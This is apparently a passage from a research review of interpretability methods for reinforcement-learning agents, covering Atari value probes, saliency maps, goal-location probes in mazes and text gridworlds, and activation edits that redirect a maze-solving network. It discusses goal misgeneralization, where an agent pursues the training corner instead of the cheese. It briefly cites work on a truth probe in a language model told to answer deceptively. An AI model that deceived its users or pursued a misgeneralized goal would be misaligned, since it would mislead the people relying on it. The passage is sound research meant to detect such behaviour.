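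The estimates can also differ from the game's points. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 during training, and DQNs usually learn from rewards clipped in this way. In the version of Pacman that Zahavy and colleagues used, a bonus box was worth 100 points and an ordinary pellet was worth 1, but the network gave low values to states where the box was visible. A researcher who fitted a probe to the points would be looking for a quantity the network had never learned to predict.

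Zahavy and colleagues also compared the value estimates with the rewards. They grouped the states into clusters and calculated each cluster's value from how often the agent moved between clusters and how much reward it collected on the way. These values were very close to the network's average estimates. This is a coarse test of TD consistency, and a lenient one, because the value estimate was one of three coordinates that defined the clusters and agreement with the estimates was one of four criteria for choosing among candidate clusterings.

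### Saliency maps for policy and value

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made separate maps for the policy and for value. Their agents had one network with a memory, whose last layer had a unit for each action and one more unit trained to estimate value. They blurred a small patch of the current frame, recorded how much the outputs changed, and repeated this across the screen. If I is the original frame and I′ the blurred one, the saliency of a patch is

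- for the policy: ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², where π lists the scores that the network converts into action probabilities
- for value: ½[V(I) − V(I′)]²

The policy and value saliency maps often highlighted different regions. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted an alien before the agent shot at it, and the value map highlighted the same alien shortly before the hit. In Breakout, the value map showed little activity until the agent began its tunnel. Within 20 frames, the map highlighted the far left of the wall, and it kept doing so for the next 70 frames.

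Because the formula squares the difference, a value map doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the value estimate. If the estimate is 5 and blurring a patch changes it to 4 or to 6, the saliency is 0.5 in both cases. Low saliency is also hard to interpret. In Pong, the policy map showed high saliency on the agent's own paddle and almost none on the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised a winning sequence against a predictable opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and the network's memory of earlier frames may have supplied the ball's path.

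"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" tested its saliency method on agents with a known shortcut. The agents were networks trained to copy an expert player, and a row of pixels added to each frame showed them the expert's move. Control agents received random pixels in the same place. The two groups played indistinguishably, but the maps highlighted the added pixels only for the agents that were shown the expert's move. This is good evidence that a policy map can reveal what a network relies on. The networks learned only to predict moves, so the test does not cover value maps.

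### Changing the game to test an explanation

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how well researchers had supported explanations based on saliency maps, which had become common. The survey covered 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Researchers had run further experiments for only three of these claims. In one, Annasamy and Sycara placed an extra pellet beside the route that a Ms. Pacman agent had followed in training. The agent did not eat the pellet and repeated its old moves, so it had not learned a general goal of eating pellets, although pellets had earned it rewards.

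*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) presents a method for generating game frames that are especially good, bad or critical according to an agent's outputs. For one Seaquest agent, frames that maximised the value estimate for any single action often showed the oxygen nearly gone, even though surfacing was then the only sensible move. When the researchers ran the agent, it died mainly of suffocation.

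To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues proposed a standard form in which researchers state which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. They then moved the relevant objects while keeping the supposed meaning the same. For this they used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. Unlike blurred frames, the resulting frames could occur in the game.

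They did not retest the 46 claims. Instead they formed three hypotheses from the saliency maps of their own agents, including the popular idea that Breakout agents aim at tunnels. None of the three held up. (In Amidar, the player walks along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies.)

| Hypothesis | Change to the game | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent recognises a tunnel and aims at it | Moved the bricks sideways, in some cases with the ball and paddle | Saliency around the tunnel depended on where it was |
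| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to find its way | Froze the score, counted it down, or set it to zero or random numbers | Performance changed by varying amounts, but saliency on the score barely did |
| The Amidar agent watches for enemies close to it | Moved enemies nearer and farther away | Saliency did not depend on distance |

The results are stronger evidence against saliency maps than against the hypotheses about behaviour. In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues measured saliency but not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that always digs on the same side could be aiming at that tunnel without recognising tunnels elsewhere. In Amidar, scrambling the score made the agent play worse, so the agent was using the display in some way. The map was just as bright when the score was frozen as when it was random, so it didn't show how the agent used the score.

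### Attributing value to objects in CoinRun

A value map is more informative if it shows whether each object raises or lowers the estimate. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents such maps for CoinRun, the coin-collecting game that Hänni suggested studying. CoinRun, which is not an Atari game, generates new levels at random, each with a coin at the end. The coin is the only reward, so the value output estimates the probability of reaching it, slightly discounted for delay.

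They used a method called integrated gradients. Let a be the activations of a hidden layer and F(a) the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The attribution to each activation is

aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

The method scales the whole layer up from zero to its actual activations and adds up each activation's contribution to the value estimate along the way. The attributions sum to F(a) − F(0), so together they account for the whole change in the estimate. Hilton and his co-authors then grouped the attributions into a few features, most of which responded to recognisable objects. Coins usually raised the value estimate, and enemies and buzzsaws usually lowered it.

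The features explained some errors in the estimate. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw. Neither error affected what the agent did.

As a stronger test, they edited the weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each model failed, by cause.

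| Model | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits had specific effects on behaviour, which no saliency map can demonstrate. But the edits were incomplete. The agent still avoided buzzsaws much better than when it could not see them at all, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

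The experiment shows that the network uses the same object detectors to estimate value and to choose actions. Although the features came from the value output, the edits do not show that the agent acts on its value estimate, because the policy and value outputs are separate units in the last layer and both draw on the edited features.

Attribution does not identify the agent's goal either. Hilton and colleagues point out that long walls appear at the end of every level along with the coin. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with equally accurate estimates. Later experiments that moved the coin suggest that CoinRun agents head for the end of the level, whether or not the coin is there.

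The value output can also act as a step counter, like the probe in the three-state corridor. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 fixed levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each one, apparently because the network had memorised how many steps remained. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. This agent completed almost all of its training levels but fewer than two thirds of new ones. With 100,000 training levels, two researchers judged at least 70% of the features interpretable, though they considered these ratings subjective. Varied levels seem to help a network base its estimate on the situation rather than the time step.

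### Ball positions and scores in learned simulators

Some newer agents learn partly inside a simulator, a network trained to predict the next frames of the game. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines two such simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS divides each frame into 16 coded patches and predicts the codes that come next, while DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang took 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong, read the true positions and scores from the console's memory, and trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict them. The table shows the best layer's R² for Breakout.

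| Source | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The simulators seem to make the ball's position easier to read than from the pixels, and in Pong the linear probe scores for the ball reached 0.97 or 0.98. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because the pixel probe's strongly negative scores suggest that it overfitted its training frames. For the paddle and the game score, the pixels alone were enough.

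Zhang then pushed the activations in one layer of IRIS along each probe's direction and measured how much the predicted codes changed. Larger pushes caused larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97. Pushing along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of pushing along the ball's. Zhang takes this as evidence that the simulator uses these directions, but pushing further along almost any direction would produce larger changes, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Showing that a push along the ball's direction moves the ball in the predicted frame would be more convincing.

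The study did not probe a policy, returns or value. Knowing the ball's position is necessary for estimating value in Breakout, but it is not sufficient. Suppose the ball is about to land on the left or the right, the paddle is on the left or the right, and the agent keeps the ball in play only if the sides match. Code left as −1 and right as +1, with b for the ball and p for the paddle. The chance of success is

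(1 + bp)/2

If all four combinations are equally common, neither b nor p alone gives any information about success, and no weighted sum of them is correlated with it. A nonlinear probe could predict success perfectly by multiplying b by p, but the probe would be doing a calculation that the network may never have done.

In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQNs to reach one location in a maze, froze the learned features, and used them to train value estimates for other locations. The features could speed up learning when a nonlinear network computed the new values from them, but not when a linear function did. A linear probe may therefore miss a value that the network's features make easy to compute.

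### The score as a rival to value

The displayed score is a bigger problem for an unsupervised search, because it can satisfy TD consistency almost perfectly. Let S be the score so far and C any constant, and suppose a probe outputs v = C − S. When the agent earns a reward r, the score rises by r and the output falls by r. Without discounting, the TD error is

r + (C − S − r) − (C − S) = 0

The only exception is the last step, where the error is the difference between the final score and C. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error on every other step is a hundredth of the probe's next output. The probe also varies across states, so a variance term would not exclude it. If every episode ended with the same total, the output would match the undiscounted returns, because the remaining points would be that total minus the points already earned. But this probe assigns the same value to a ball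 heading for the paddle and a ball that the agent is about to miss.

Zhang could read the score almost perfectly from the pixels, so networks can easily obtain this information, and they sometimes use it. The 2020 paper *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* examined networks trained to predict the reward of each step from the screen. In Seaquest, the score display was the most consistently salient region, and hiding it made the predictions much noisier. In Breakout, hiding it made no difference. A network can predict the reward by detecting whether the display has changed, without representing what the agent did to earn it.

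Zahavy and colleagues suspected that DQNs depend on the score too. Breakout's second screen differs from its first only in the score, but the agents of the time usually stopped at around 450 of the 896 available points. Zahavy and colleagues proposed training an agent without the score pixels, and the 2020 study also recommends removing the display. Hiding the score would also make a search for value representations more informative, although in Breakout the number of missing bricks would still reveal much of it.

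### The missing test

Recent work still focuses on attention, simulators and tools. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues the research on what agents attend to, and *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) provides a version of the console as a fully known test case for explanation methods. None of these studies, early or recent, tests a label-free search for value in the policy of an agent that plays an Atari game alone. The closest attempt is the Pong study by Dumas and colleagues, which needed a second player's view.

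A DQN would be convenient for such a test. Researchers could hide the score, search an earlier layer for a value estimate without using rewards or the network's outputs, and then compare what they find with both the value output and the actual returns. A separate policy network would be harder to test because it isn't trained to estimate value. Atari emulators can restore a saved state, so in either case researchers could also compare the probe's forecasts for chosen and rejected actions.

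## Reading the target's location in mazes and gridworlds

An agent that moves towards an object needs to track where the object is, but it can ignore anything that does not affect its route. A researcher could therefore identify the agent's target by placing several objects in the environment, training probes to read each object's location, and checking which locations remain readable in the layers that choose the actions. The method does not need rewards or an opponent, but it does need labels for where the objects are, and the real target has to be among them.

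### Three maze networks

In 2023, Paul Colognese and colleagues tried to read the target's location from networks that steer a mouse through mazes from the Procgen suite. Each network received an image of the whole maze. One had learned to reach a piece of cheese, another had trained with the goal at the top right, and a third was untrained, with random weights.

They predicted that the cheese's location would be easiest to read in the network trained to find it, and this was true in the middle and later layers. But probes also beat chance on the untrained network. Its convolutional layers roughly preserve the image's layout, and its residual connections copy earlier activations forward, so an object's location can survive many layers even without training.

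In the next experiment, the cheese-seeking network took one step in each of 1,500 mazes that contained both the cheese and a red gem. The locations of the cheese and the mouse stayed readable in the middle and later layers, but the gem's location did not, and was only about as readable as in the untrained network. The gem's appearance might explain this difference, since its location was harder to read than the cheese's even from the raw image. The mouse is evidence against that explanation, because its location was harder still to read from the image but was easy to read in the later layers.

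Colognese and colleagues presented these experiments as an initial exploration and noted two limitations. The probes cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the cheese from one that avoids it, since both need to represent its location. They also could not identify the goal of the network trained with the goal at the top right, because all three networks represented that corner. If a target never moves, training can encode the route to it in the weights, so the activations need not represent its location.

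### What a probe's score measures

The team at first treated probe scores as a stand-in for mutual information, which measures how much an observer with unlimited computing power could learn about the cheese's location from the activations. A reader pointed out that this was wrong. The network computes its activations from the image, and computation cannot add mutual information about the maze, so the image has at least as much of it as any layer, however well a probe performs on that layer.

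What a probe measures is *usable information*, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined for a limited observer. If X is the activations, Y is the cheese's location and V is the set of probes the researcher allows, the usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

A probe's surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true location. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any probe in V can achieve with the activations as input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without them. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in any of four squares, so the surprise without the activations is 2 bits. If the best linear probe narrows the location to two equally likely squares, 1 bit remains and the other is usable. A more powerful probe might extract both bits from the same activations.

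Processing can increase usable information, just as decrypting a message makes it easier to read without adding anything to it. A location can therefore be easier to read in a middle layer than in the image. If the probe's score falls, the network may have discarded the location or stored it in a form that the probe cannot read.

### How far the location survives

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, traced the cheese's location to the outputs of a similar maze network. They trained linear probes to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese on a particular square from 2,000 mazes without cheese. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of a probe's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of mazes with cheese that it detects).

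| Part of the network | F1 |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 99.9% |
| Outputs of the six residual blocks | 99.9–100% |
| New computation inside those blocks | 0–69% |
| Fully connected layer | 68% |
| Action output | 81% |
| Value output | 3% |

On balanced data, a probe that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. By that standard, only the first layer, the block outputs and the action output clearly contain usable information about the cheese. The block outputs' high scores may come largely from the residual connections, which would carry the location forward whether or not the network used it. The action output's score is more interesting because nothing copies the image there. But cheese on that square changes which way the mouse should go, so the probe may be reading the chosen move instead of the location.

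The layers that choose actions may need only the target's direction, not its location. In the cube-moving gridworld of Hyeon and colleagues, directions without distances were nearly enough to pick the best action, with a shortfall of 0.0003, compared with 0.23 for the value alone. An agent could therefore reduce "the cheese is nine squares up and four to the right" to "up and to the right" and still head for the cheese.

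The way an agent learns also affects what its layers preserve. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks on the same maze, identical except for their outputs. The deep Q-network developed similar activations for positions that are mirror images within the task, which also have equal values. The network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) developed similar activations for positions with the same best move. Only 5% of pairs with the same best move were also mirror images, so this overlap cannot explain the PPO result. A third network, which learned values but gathered its data as PPO does, resembled the deep Q-network. A location may therefore become harder to read in the later layers of a PPO-trained policy simply because the network organises its activity by move.

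### A language model in text gridworlds

Arghal and colleagues probed a much larger agent, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a grid as text, with one token for each square, and asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing and then chose one move. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

GPT-OSS-20B made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a similar test from animal research, in which experimenters move the water in a maze. A rat that keeps walking to the old place is acting out of habit, while one that stops after minimal training shows evidence of a goal. By this behavioural standard, GPT-OSS-20B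 was pursuing the goal square, so it is a suitable model to search for a goal representation.

Arghal et al. recorded activations at three formatting tokens just before the model began to reason and three just after it finished. They trained a probe to use these activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding (used to bring smaller grids up to 15×15). Applying the probe to every square produced a decoded map. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1% of squares correctly and a small neural network classified 75.7%.

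They took this gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but the design of the linear probe could also produce it. The probe's score for "goal" is

w·a + ux + vy + c

where a is the activations, x and y are the coordinates of the square, and the other letters are learned weights. The score for "open floor" has the same form. When the probe compares the two labels, the activations shift the result by the same amount for every square, so it ranks the squares in the same order in every grid. It has no way to match a square's coordinates with a stored location, even if the activations encode the goal's row and column in the simplest linear form. A neural network can make that match. Predicting the goal's row and column directly from the activations would be a fairer test of linear encoding.

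Arghal and colleagues also trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the number of steps to the goal. The linear probe did about as well as the nonlinear one before reasoning (R² of 0.42 versus 0.40) and better after reasoning (0.47 versus 0.36). The distance to the goal determines the value of a position in these grids, so this is also a test for value, with modest success. Some of the accuracy may come from the size of the grid alone, because larger grids have longer routes.

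The nonlinear probe found the goal square in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but its precision was low because it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. The training procedure probably contributed to this. A 15×15 grid has one goal among 225 squares, and the researchers repeated examples of rare labels until all labels were equally common, which encourages a probe to predict rare labels too often. The square with the highest goal probability was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even in the largest grids.

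After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, and the goal became harder to locate. The model's next move became easier to decode, with a separate probe's accuracy rising from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% after, against 25% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from a broad map towards the choice of a move. The model may not have lost the location, though, because the probes read only a few tokens and the model can still look back at the grid in its prompt.

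This pattern fits poorly with the idea behind the maze experiments, that the target is whatever remains readable closest to the action. By that standard, GPT-OSS-20B would appear to drop the goal just as it chose how to reach it.

### Comparing moves with the decoded map

Researchers can also use a decoded map to check whether an agent's mistakes make sense given what it seems to believe, which partly addresses the problem of separating beliefs from desires. Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. They concluded that many of the failures came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

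They also calculated the reverse, the share of moves that were wrong on the map but optimal on the true grid.

| Grid | Moves optimal on true grid | Moves optimal on map | Wrong on true grid, optimal on map | Wrong on map, optimal on true grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% | 86.6% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% | 61.1% |

If the probe's maps accurately recorded the model's beliefs, they should predict its moves better than the true grid does. Their predictions were clearly worse in small grids and no better in large ones, so many of the errors on the maps are probably the probe's rather than the model's.

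Some of the 57.9% could also arise by chance. If the goal is several squares to the agent's right in an open grid, moving up is a mistake. But if the probe places the goal one row too high, moving up is optimal on the decoded map. If the probe were equally likely to be one row too high or too low, half of all such mistakes would look optimal on the decoded map, even if the probe's errors had nothing to do with the model's beliefs. Moving the goal on each map in a random direction, by about the same distance as the probe's error, would show how much of the figure to expect by chance.

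Arghal and colleagues also accepted a move if it was optimal for any of several likely positions of the agent and the goal. With three or more candidates, the maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did, which the researchers interpret as planning under uncertainty. But extra candidates can add acceptable moves and never remove any, so a fair comparison needs to give the true grid the same number of candidates, placed around the true positions.

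### The useless key and the failed edits

Some grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, GPT-OSS-20B always collected the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games described in its training data.

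The key would be a good test object because it is irrelevant to the assigned task but sometimes attracts the model. If probes for targets work, the key's location should be easier to read in runs where the model goes for the key than in runs where it does not. The study could not test this because its probes had no label for the key.

Arghal and colleagues used *activation patching* to test whether the decoded locations affected the model's moves. This method replaces activations from one run with those from another. They paired 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent and had no optimal move in common. They kept only pairs in which the model chose correctly on both grids. They then replaced activations at the tokens for the whole grid, the tokens for the changed squares, or the tokens just before or after reasoning.

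Replacing one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing all layers together changed it, but only at the grid's tokens or immediately before the answer. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs, as it should have.

The successful edits are not very informative. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer may only copy the answer. The failed edits are more informative because they include edits to the middle layer at the tokens where the probes worked best. A probe can decode the goal's location there, but changing the activity did not affect the move, so that layer alone does not meet the definition of a goal representation. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across layers, but describe the experiments as preliminary.

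### A goal or a perceived object

Both the maze images and the text grids show where the target is, so a network may encode its location just from processing the input. Comparing the target with an irrelevant object helps to test this, and the red gem is the clearest example. But the mouse's location also stayed readable in the same network, even though the mouse was not the target. Similarly, an agent that has to avoid a buzzsaw would need to track its location. Comparison with an irrelevant object can therefore help to show which locations matter to the route, but not which of them is the target.

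An object that is irrelevant to the task can also remain readable. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word representations. When the networks started with random word representations instead, accuracy with the same past-tense training was about 61%.

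Probing an untrained network shows how much a probe can read before the network has learned anything. The result depends heavily on whether the input contains the answer. Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves, without being shown the board. Probes can read the board from its activations, but *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that they fail on a randomly initialised copy, so the trained network must have worked out the position. In the mazes, probes had some success even on the untrained network, so what matters is how much better they did on the trained one. Arghal and colleagues report no such comparison for GPT-OSS-20B. Even if they had, the work of Ravichander and colleagues suggests that a language model may track symbols in a grid because of its general training, whatever its current task.

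A more informative control is to give agents different goals in the same environment, as Han and colleagues did in their emoji mazes. The cheese experiments did this only partly, because the other trained network had learned to reach a corner instead of the gem.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents that would suit a fuller test. The agents learned to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, and some had a second stage of training on another object. Each agent was then tested in mazes with two objects to see which it reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs, so the preferences were fairly consistent. However, they did not always match the latest training goal. Agents generalised more by shape than by colour, and preferences from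 the first stage often persisted after the second. A probe study on such agents should therefore compare the locations it can read with the objects the agents choose, as well as with the objects that earned rewards.

For a language model, changing the instruction would be simpler. The same grid could contain a goal symbol and a key, and the prompt could specify either one as the target. The objects and the pretrained network would be identical, so any change in which location was easier to read from the network's activity would have to come from the task. Halvagal and colleagues found that language models organise their activity differently when prompts describe the same kind of navigation problem in different ways.

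A map and a goal can also occur separately. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained small language models on paths through grids. The model trained on random walks, which have no target, developed a map-like representation of space. Those trained on shortest paths to a target instead relied on the directions in their input, even after further training on random walks. Finding a map, or failing to find one, is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has a goal.

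Perception is a less likely explanation when the input does not show the goal. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a network learned to predict the behaviour of agents that visited a series of subgoals in a gridworld. The data did not state which subgoal an agent was pursuing, but a linear probe could partly recover it, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. The network had therefore inferred something about a goal, rather than just locating an object. But that goal, like the TD errors in Llama's gridworld, belonged to the agents whose behaviour was being predicted.

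Even a probe that passes all these controls may read activity that the network does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in a language model instructed to answer deceptively. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most heavily were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features in both groups changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that only the probe favoured and 1% for 16 random ones. A location probe could have the same weakness, so researchers also need to alter the activity it reads, as *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) did with activity that tracks the cheese.

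## Changing internal activity and watching where the agent goes

To check whether a network uses the cheese's location when choosing a move, researchers can change the activations without changing the maze. If they edit the activations to represent the cheese on a different square, and the network uses those activations to choose its moves, the agent should go to that square even though nothing is there.

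How the agent gets there also matters, because many edits change an agent's moves without changing its target. For example, an edit that makes "left" more likely sends the agent left from every square, even into a wall. If the edit has moved the target, the agent should go left from some squares and right from others, taking the correct turns about as well as when it heads for the real cheese. Setting activity to zero, as Xu and colleagues did with value neurons, cannot provide this evidence because it gives the network no new target.

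Edits can also distinguish an agent that seeks the cheese from one that avoids it, which probes cannot do. If an edit makes both agents represent the cheese at a particular square, only the first will approach that square. The method needs no rewards and no opponent, but the researcher needs a good guess about which activity to edit.

### The cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Ulisse Mini and colleagues, 2023) tested such edits on a network that moves a mouse through mazes. The network came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which showed that an agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner may still go there when the cheese is elsewhere. In this network's training mazes, the cheese was always within the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze,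 the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner.

The mazes have no loops, so the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a single point, the decision square. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in about 5,200 mazes and predicted its choice from three distances: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the decision square, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. Their predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent reaches the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when these distances were short.

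They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. However, an agent with a single measure of success could also behave this way. Suppose it values the cheese at 1 and the corner at 2, and discounts both by a factor of 0.9 per step. It will choose the cheese only if the cheese is at least seven steps closer than the corner, so its choice will also depend on the layout.

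Two details of the data fit this explanation less well. First, the explanation implies that the distance from the decision square to the corner should matter as much as the distance to the cheese. But the distance to the corner alone predicted the mouse's choice no better than always guessing the cheese, though it might still help in combination with the distance to the cheese. Second, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese seemed to matter beyond the number of steps, even though the mouse cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the tendency to seek it. The evidence that straight-line distance matters is thin, however. Leaving it out lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Across 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, it had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

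### Eleven channels and one activation

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly follows the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of the activity and found 11 channels that track the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with activations from other mazes. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure would have been 0% if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so they must also carry something else that affects the choice.

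A second test measured the average change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location matters in the expected direction, but the swap still has 70% of its effect when the location stays the same. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is somewhat weaker than they expected. They may have picked channels that have large effects on behaviour whatever their content. But most squares offer no choice between the cheese and the corner, so an average over all squares probably understates the effect at the squares that do.

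In the most striking experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the edited location, much as it sometimes ignored real cheese. In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, replacing the activations of one layer at a time never changed the model's move.

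To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and tried to send the mouse to each square in turn. They took the probability of the correct action at every step of the direct path and calculated the geometric mean:

[π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These per-step averages can make the control seem stronger than it is. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695. It can recover from a wrong move, so it would arrive more often than that, but the control is partial.

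Steering the mouse to squares far from the route to the top right corner was harder, though the edits raised the path probability there too. Real cheese attracted the mouse more reliably than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. The edits may also have been less reliable partly because one large activation only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces. But editing several channels worked better than making a larger change to one, which suggests that the network spreads information about the cheese over many channels.

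### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

An edit to channel 55 might make the mouse perceive cheese where there is none, or it might change what the mouse wants. Another experiment by Mini and colleagues helps distinguish these possibilities. They recorded the layer's activations in a maze with cheese and again with the cheese removed, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations as the mouse moved through the maze made it much less likely to head for the cheese.

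The vector seems to encode mainly that there is cheese at a particular place, rather than how strongly the mouse wants it. In most of the mazes examined, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it had no effect, though adding a vector for desire should have made the mouse keener. A vector for desire should also work wherever the cheese is, but this one transferred to another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position.

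Channel 55 still fits the definition of a goal representation, because it stores a location that the mouse steers towards. The weights of later layers, which none of these edits changed, presumably make the mouse approach that location. A researcher could still use the channel to redirect the agent. For example, writing a gem's location into it might make the mouse seek the gem as though it were cheese.

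A separate mechanism seems to draw the mouse to the corner. Mini and colleagues made a second vector by comparing a maze that has an open path to the extreme top right with one that does not. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the corner.

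Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a network from the same 2021 work that was drawn to the corner. In a maze without cheese, the network gave moving up a probability of more than 80%. To check whether it simply preferred going up, they built a maze in which the mouse had to go left to get closer to the corner, and it went left with a probability of 96%. With cheese at the bottom left, the mouse moved right with a probability of 69%. A saliency map highlighted the top right strongly and the cheese only faintly.

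If the mouse were using the corner as a stage on the way to the cheese, it should head for the cheese when placed in the corner. Instead, it moved down with a probability of about 51%, and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. The corner therefore seems to attract the mouse in its own right, although each of these tests used only one maze.

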